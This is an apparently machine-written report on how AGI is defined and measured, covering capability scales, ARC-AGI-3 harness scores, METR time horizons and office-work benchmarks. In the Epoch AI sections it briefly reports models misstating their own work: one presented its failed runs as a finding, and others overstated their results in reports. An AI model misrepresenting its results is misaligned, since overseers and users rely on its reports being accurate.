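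| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

Levels 2 and above compare a system with people who have the relevant skill. A model's English writing, for example, is compared with that of adults who are fluent and literate in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on some.

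A model that matches or beats the median skilled adult on 70% of tasks is a Competent AGI if "most" tasks means 60%, but only an Emerging AGI if it means 90%. Morris and colleagues did not specify the percentage. They expected it to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also proposed no set of tasks, so nobody can calculate an official level for a 2026 model.

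The scale helps explain why people who agree on what a model can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI: their definitions correspond to different levels. Morris and colleagues assign level 1 to the view that the language models of 2023 were already AGI, level 2 to Legg's own definition and level 4 to OpenAI's.

On this scale, AGI requires a system to be able to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help. Physical ability makes a system more general but is not required.

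Google DeepMind's scale has only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead propose several levels of generality, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) says these depend on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that no fixed procedure governs how the scale's levels or their benchmarks may change. Google DeepMind also builds some of the models the scale would rate.

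### A profile of mental abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, supply the list of tasks that the levels lack. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which human test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each of ten abilities is worth up to 10 points, and AGI requires all 100:

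| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
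| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film seen last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Because each ability has a maximum score, a model cannot make up for poor vision with superhuman mathematics. The total can still mislead, since a model could score 90 with no long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a system to a person with amnesia and recommend reporting all ten scores.

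The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could form lasting memories of what a user told it. Developers work around this by letting models read very long conversations or search through stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues think these workarounds create false confidence, because they use a lot of computation and do not scale to weeks of accumulated experience. Users may care less whether a model has lasting memory if a workaround gives the right answer.

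The team published scores only for these two models. Later progress on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, would add little to the total. The team counts these tests under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had 7 of 10 points, so a perfect score there would raise its total only from 57 to 60. A 2026 model would need large gains in memory, vision and speed to get close to 100. Different graders could also reach different totals, because the definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions.

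Google DeepMind published its own list of ten faculties in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, include attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is the ability to monitor one's own thinking. They propose three steps:

1. Test the AI system on many private tasks for each faculty.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
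3. Show what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty.

Scoring above the sample's median on all ten is a lower bar than Competent AGI for any skill that few people have. Most adults cannot program, for example, so a model that writes one working program may beat the median adult but not the median programmer.

Burnell and colleagues published profiles only of hypothetical systems. Several faculties, including learning and attention, still lack good tests. Many existing tests are public, so models may have trained on the answers.

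The two lists also treat physical abilities differently. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. The theory they started from does include such abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists smell, touch, the sense of one's own movement and physical coordination among the theory's sixteen broad abilities. Burnell and colleagues count motor movements as one kind of output a system can produce, alongside speech and text. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives sensorimotor ability half the total weight, so a model with perfect cognitive scores but no ability to sense or move would get 50%.

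### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The definition concerns something that matters to workers and investors, and it does not depend on a psychological theory. But the charter does not explain how to add up different kinds of work, so "most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages.

It is also unclear whether the definition covers physical work. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant it to, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. Including physical work would make the definition much harder to meet for a system that works only through a computer. If 40% of all economically valuable work required physical presence, such a system would have to outperform people at more than five sixths of the remaining work to exceed half of the total (0.5 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.83).

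A system may also be able to do a job that nobody uses it for, perhaps because the law requires a human. Morris and colleagues therefore prefer to measure what a system could do. Profit is an even less direct measure of ability. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone, which isn't intelligent, has earned billions.

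OpenAI's launch results for Astra included no test against the company's charter. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI gave no score on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks.

### Learning new tasks efficiently

François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a test of skill alone does not measure intelligence, because a developer can give a system skill by using enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word.

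In Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, the test taker has to work out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format with harder rules, and people take about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The best commercial model scored 37.6% on it at the end of 2025, according to ARC Prize. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. In a public game with the code name ls20, the player moves a block through a maze. A symbol in the corner of the screen has to match the one on the exit, and the player can change it by stepping on certain tiles. The player has a limited number of moves and three lives. Nobody explains any of this, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules, and later levels combine what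 earlier ones taught. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the launch paper, describes how a model plays:

1. It receives the screen as a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours.
2. It chooses one action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell.
3. It receives the new screen and chooses again, with no time limit on each move.

The score for a level compares the number of actions a person needed, h, with the number the model needed, a:

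level score = (h/a)², with h/a limited to 1.15

If the person needed 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so a model that finishes only the first three levels of a five-level game, as efficiently as the person, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

ARC Prize reports that people can solve all the games, but this does not mean everyone can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion if at least two of them completed every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

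### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

At launch, no leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Scores then rose within six months:

| Model | Score with the standard harness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives results with a second harness, which it calls the provider adapter:

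| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The standard harness and the adapter differ mainly in memory. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapter preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. A person working under the standard harness would have to work out the game again from their own notes before every move. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with the reasoning effort set to none.

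OpenAI had found the same effect in July. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% while using about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI uses these settings in its own products, and they contain no advice about the games, unlike a harness built for particular games. One such harness, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

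The adapter score is therefore the better guide to what Astra can do in ordinary use, while the standard score is better for comparing it with earlier models. News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It reduced each game to a compact set of rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan its moves. However, the run was expensive. If the $18,817 covered each of the 55 games in the semi-private set once, each game cost about $340. ARC Prize paid its human testers at most about $21 a game ($115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each one they solved). The score also doesn't account for the data and computing power used to train the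 model, although Chollet's original definition took prior experience into account.

Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, all in November 2026.

Broader indices differed on how much better the first Astra was. It led the Epoch Capabilities Index with 169 points, but Artificial Analysis gave it 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and below Claude Fable 5.1's 66, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). The two organisations combine different tests, so a model can improve greatly in one kind of ability but barely rise on an index that gives that ability little weight.

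### Why a full score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize said when it released ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove AGI, and repeated this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules, a clear way to win and a small set of possible actions, while real work often has none of these. A manager trying to improve a failing product, for example, may not know what success would look like, and the same decision can have different results on different days.

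Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of scaling, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he took Astra's shorthand as support for that view. But he thought the main question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

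The results of ARC Prize's 2026 contest are further evidence that a high score need not mean general ability. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs, a research group, won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%. Contest entries can be built for these games alone, so the result shows that a specialised program can do well on a test intended to measure generality. The score is not directly comparable with Astra's, because the contest uses a different private set of games.

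### Astra against other proposed tests

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, a research association, compared the model with a wide range of proposed tests in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It was responding to Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president, who had both said that AGI had arrived without naming a test or a threshold. The paper concludes that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Astra's results covered several of the proposed dimensions, but nobody had tested it directly on others.

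The proposals differ greatly in what they demand:

- **Turing's imitation game** asks whether a person can tell the machine from a human in conversation. For this test, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.
- **The Coffee Test**, from Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar home.
- **The Employment Test**, from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, asks whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid to do.
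- **The Marcus–Brundage tasks** come from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027.

Marcus and Brundage regard success on at least eight of their ten tasks as strong evidence of generality:

1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarise it accurately.
2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text.
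3. Write engaging short biographies without inventing facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help.
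9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
10. Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

The evidence is strongest for the fourth and tenth tasks. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions, and GPT-5.6 Sol had already won a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after its training data ended. OpenAI also used Astra to put a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, into checkable form. The book and screenplay tasks are harder to settle because they need a jury.

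The Navier–Stokes solution came from a more capable internal model. The AGI Society notes that abilities spread over several systems do not show that any one of them is general. A company with one model that proves theorems and another that plays games might pass two of the ten tasks without having a single system that can do both.

### Shifting standards or poor tests?

Tests can rule out AGI much more easily than they can establish it. Morris and colleagues observe that ruling it out only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Passing a test shows only that the system can do what was in it. Modern models pass some versions of the imitation game, an early example of such a test, but Morris and colleagues argue that it often measures how easy people are to fool.

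Popular tests also become targets for training. ARC Prize suspects that this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, either by accident or on purpose. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the successful ones. During one test, Gemini 3's reasoning used the correct ARC number codes for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. Some recent scores also fit this suspicion. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. But ARC-AGI-3 consists of games that also require exploration and memory, so the gap does not prove that the model had trained on similar puzzles.

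These are faults in the tests, and replacing a faulty test does not change the standard. ARC Prize has made three generations of tests while keeping the same basic idea of intelligence since 2019. Its launch paper describes the remaining gap between AI and people as a moving target.

Standards have sometimes changed as well. In 2022 Marcus proposed five tasks, which Morris and colleagues list: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and translating proofs. His later list with Brundage keeps all of these except cooking, which makes it easier because a system no longer needs a body. But it also becomes much harder by adding prize-winning books and discoveries, which almost no human could produce. A system needs to complete only eight of the ten tasks, though, so it could pass without the two hardest.

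*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* includes resistance to this kind of change among its criteria for a good definition. Marcus and Brundage partly meet this criterion by fixing their tasks, pass mark and deadline in advance. A stronger test would also fix the judges, the harness and the human comparison group, and keep the questions private.

In 2024 Chollet proposed that the series of tests should end when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, which he said would mean that AGI had arrived. The models of late 2026 don't meet that standard, because they still often fail at counting objects and other visual tasks that people find easy.

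## How well do current models do research and paid work?

The best models of late 2026 outperform experts on some research problems, mostly ones with a clear goal and a checkable answer. They do worse on messier work, where much of the job is deciding what to do and recognising a good result. They still make mistakes in such work that an employer would not accept.

### Proofs and calculations

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community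 certified it the next day.

Some physics calculations are almost as easy to check. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own code, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each. The team had at first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

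One problem asks for the Page time, a quantity from black-hole research, of a particular four-dimensional system. A solver would be expected to:

1. find a 2020 paper that solves a similar problem in five dimensions;
2. adapt its equations to four;
3. write a program to solve them, taking care at the points where they break down;
4. work out the answer from the solutions.

One of the 2020 paper's authors needed about a day for this. Without web access, Astra still solved 92% of the 50 problems, which suggests that it has memorised much of the literature.

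Chandra and colleagues did not discard problems that models could solve, so the set is fairly representative of this kind of calculation. But it contains no important open problems, because the team advised contributors to publish solutions to those directly. The team points out that a physicist has to construct theories, choose a good question and turn it into a calculation, and that the checkable part comes late in this process. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, found that models often complete individual derivations without meeting every requirement of a research problem. In some failures, the model applied a calculation outside the conditions in which the theory holds.

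In October, Chandra's team knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an autonomous agent. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in the field, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade the leading older physics tests and found that models had nearly reached the maximum score, which leaves little room for these tests to measure further progress.

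### How METR measures the length of a task

Most work is neither a famous theorem nor a day's calculation. METR, the nonprofit that assessed Anthropic's research, compares models by how long a task they can complete, measured in human working time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method:

1. People with relevant expertise do each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
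2. A model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The task length at which the curve passes 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

Most of the tasks involve software or machine learning. In one, the programmer has to speed up a program for trade executions by rewriting parts of it for graphics processors, without changing what it does. This takes a person about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

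The fitted curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would then complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. GPT-5 fits this pattern. METR first put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as tdo (2025) notes in *tdko's Shortform*.

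METR (2026) explains that a model's time horizon is the amount of human labour the model can replace with a 50% success rate, not the length of time it can work alone. METR adds that models usually finish much faster than people do.

Time horizons have grown very quickly. The figures for GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

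| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. On the larger task set, it doubled every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Extrapolations depend heavily on which period is used. In a year, the horizon would grow about 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate and about 17-fold at the 89-day rate.

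### Why the newest models are hard to measure

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. In January 2026 it had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had timed people on five of them, and the times for the rest were estimates. By March, Cotra considered the task set nearly saturated. The shortage of tasks that models fail is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

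The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But accounting for failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles every horizon raises the whole trend line but leaves its slope unchanged. The slope would change if, for example, METR had timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

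A steady doubling time also doesn't necessarily mean steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models, while longer tasks got harder roughly as METR assumed. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth in time horizon between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell within the easier range.

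The forum post *How to game the METR plot* objected that the scores of leading models at the time depended heavily on only 14 tasks, mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning. Companies train their models for these subjects, so the horizon may grow faster than ability at other work.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a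 substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but probably unable to automate AI research fully.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI tested models on its own regular work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Staff graded the results by hand against the requirements they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would need a model to meet all of them before handing over a task.

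In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including newer ones from both companies. None of the models met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model saves 65% of the labour. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer, and it presented these failures as a key finding about the models being tested. A report like that may meet most of the requirements, but someone has to notice the mistake, repeat the experiment and rewrite the conclusion. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow, but it produced a cluttered chart where a staff designer made a simple one.

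Models showed similar weaknesses on research tasks in the November trial. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own work may not help much.

The trial somewhat understates models' abilities because Epoch AI removes tasks that they have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but not as well as an employee. Matching an employee is the right standard for deciding whether to hand over a task, but it is too high for deciding whether a model is worth using.

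### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Studies of how well models do AI research have produced conflicting results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran every experiment, so programming skill made little difference. Compared with the best expert attempt on each task, Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a model would have first matched the best expert attempts less than four months earlier.

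Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), from the same month, asked models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

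Both findings can be true. A researcher can be very good at choosing the next experiment on a given problem without thinking of a new method, and a newer model may simply be better at both. A smaller study supports the idea that invention and judgement are the harder part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the original questions rejected both results.

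People who work with models can make up for some of the models' weaknesses. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a fine-tuning program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with only one task, which had an easily measured goal.

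### Freelance and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests models on 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. The projects were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 on average, according to The Decoder. Human graders compare the model's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count a project as automated if the model's work is at least as good.

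When the index appeared, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that about eight months later, Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8%, or about 38. Opus 4.8 managed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Part of the gain came from better software around these newer models. Fable 5.2 has since made another large gain, which Mowshowitz takes as proof that it can do work no earlier model could.

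Results on office work depend heavily on what a test includes:

- **GDPx** covers 206 tasks in fields where its makers expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, according to Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. This is the same model that finished 17 points behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's tasks.
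- **GDPval-AA** uses a judge to compare finished pieces of professional work. The cheaper Opus 5.5 was slightly ahead of Fable 5.2.
- **OSWorld 2.0** tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even a perfect score on such tests would not show that a model can do a whole job. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a third benchmark, and found that their tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. A freelance animator's job, for example, also includes finding out what the client wants, responding when the client changes their mind and deciding which projects to accept.

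### Do time horizons exaggerate what models can do at work?

The writer Ramez Naam argues that they do, and by a very large factor. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own work. Since METR has no precise horizon for the newest models, one can take a model's ECI score and use the relationship between ECI and time horizon in earlier models to estimate one. At 80% success, Naam finds these ratios:

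| Estimate or forecast | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| ECI-based horizon of the same model | 33 times | 41 times |
| ECI-based horizon of the leading models on 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |
| Horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |

The ECI-based estimate for 1 September was 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons were only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

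One reply is that METR and the companies measured different kinds of task. METR's tasks mostly come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, while an employee's request may depend on an old decision or an unwritten preference. Naam agrees that METR's approach selects for more clear-cut tasks and considers this the main reason the charts mislead. Kwa and colleagues had already found much lower performance on "messier" tasks. The gap is therefore strong evidence that a time horizon is not the length of job a company can hand to a model, but weaker evidence that METR mismeasured its own tasks. Selection can also hide progress in the companies' results, because the success rate at a given task length may barely rise if staff give better models harder work.

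Another reply is that some requests inside a company are impossible for anyone, for example because the data needed to answer a question does not exist. Even a moderate share of such tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose the other tasks follow METR's curve with a β of 0.86:

| Share of impossible tasks | Success needed on the rest to reach 80% overall | The 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of |
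|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1 |
| 10% | 89% | 2.2 |
| 15% | 94% | 5 |
| 19% | 99% | 32 |
| 20% | 100% | No horizon exists |

If 19% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, that alone would explain almost all of the 33-fold gap. The true share is unknown, and the best way to estimate it would be to have people attempt the same tasks. But a constant share of impossible tasks would shorten every horizon by the same factor, so it would not explain why OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly.

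The choice of index seems to matter less. METR's tasks are mostly software, while the ECI also counts mathematics, where GPT-6 Astra is unusually strong. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 166 points overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. At the trend rate of 16.6 points a year, the two-point gap between the overall and software scores equals about 44 days of progress. With the time horizon doubling every 89 to 131 days, using the software score would shorten the estimated horizon by only about 20% to 30%. The conversion from ECI to time horizon could still be wrong, because it extends a relationship from older models to abilities that METR can no longer measure precisely.

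Naam also considers whether Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, might be far ahead of the companies that have. Its lead on Epoch AI's tasks makes this plausible. Such a lead could explain part of the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, which use the leading models as the benchmark. It cannot explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare OpenAI's and Google's models with benchmark estimates for the same models.

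## Is AGI already here, close, or out of reach of scaling?

AGI arrived years ago by the loosest definitions but is still some way off by the strictest. The more useful debate is about what current models lack and whether more scaling would supply it. Two common objections to scaling, that models cannot represent how a world works and that they cannot solve new problems, had become much weaker by late 2026. Two others remain strong, because models do not keep learning after training and are unreliable in open-ended work.

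### The argument that AGI has already arrived

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and thirteen colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, based on early access to GPT-4. They worried that GPT-4 had seen the standard benchmarks in training, so they made up tasks that were unlikely to be on the web. They asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for coding diagrams. They then deleted the horn from the code and asked the model to put it back, which it did in the right place. They also asked for a proof, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many primes.

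Bubeck's team judged the results against a 1994 definition of intelligence signed by 52 psychologists, which includes reasoning, planning and learning from experience. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete AGI.

Critics objected that the evidence was a collection of selected examples, with few systematic scores and little comparison with people. Outsiders could not repeat the tests because OpenAI never released that version of the model. They also could not check whether the tasks were new, because OpenAI did not disclose the training data. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. Bubeck and his colleagues themselves called their approach subjective and informal. They also reported that GPT-4 was poor at planning and did not learn from experience, two of the abilities in the definition they had chosen.

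Later that year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google, argued in the magazine *Noema* that AI had become general by learning language. A language model can discuss almost any subject and follow instructions in ordinary words, even for tasks its developers never thought of. They compared these models to ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945. ENIAC was slow and often broke down, but it was already a general-purpose computer, and later machines were better versions of the same thing.

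The comparison between language models and general-purpose computers is weaker than it looks. "General-purpose" has an exact meaning for computers, which is that the machine can run any program given enough time and memory. Nobody has shown anything similar for language models, such as that they could learn any cognitive task given enough examples.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) again made the case that AGI is already here. They are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, all at universities. They wrote that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They started from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by its conversation. Their evidence, as excerpted by the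 news aggregator Briefly, includes a test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. They also cite gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed.

GPT-4.5 reached the 73% figure when instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet culture. Without that role, judges picked it as the human only 36% of the time.

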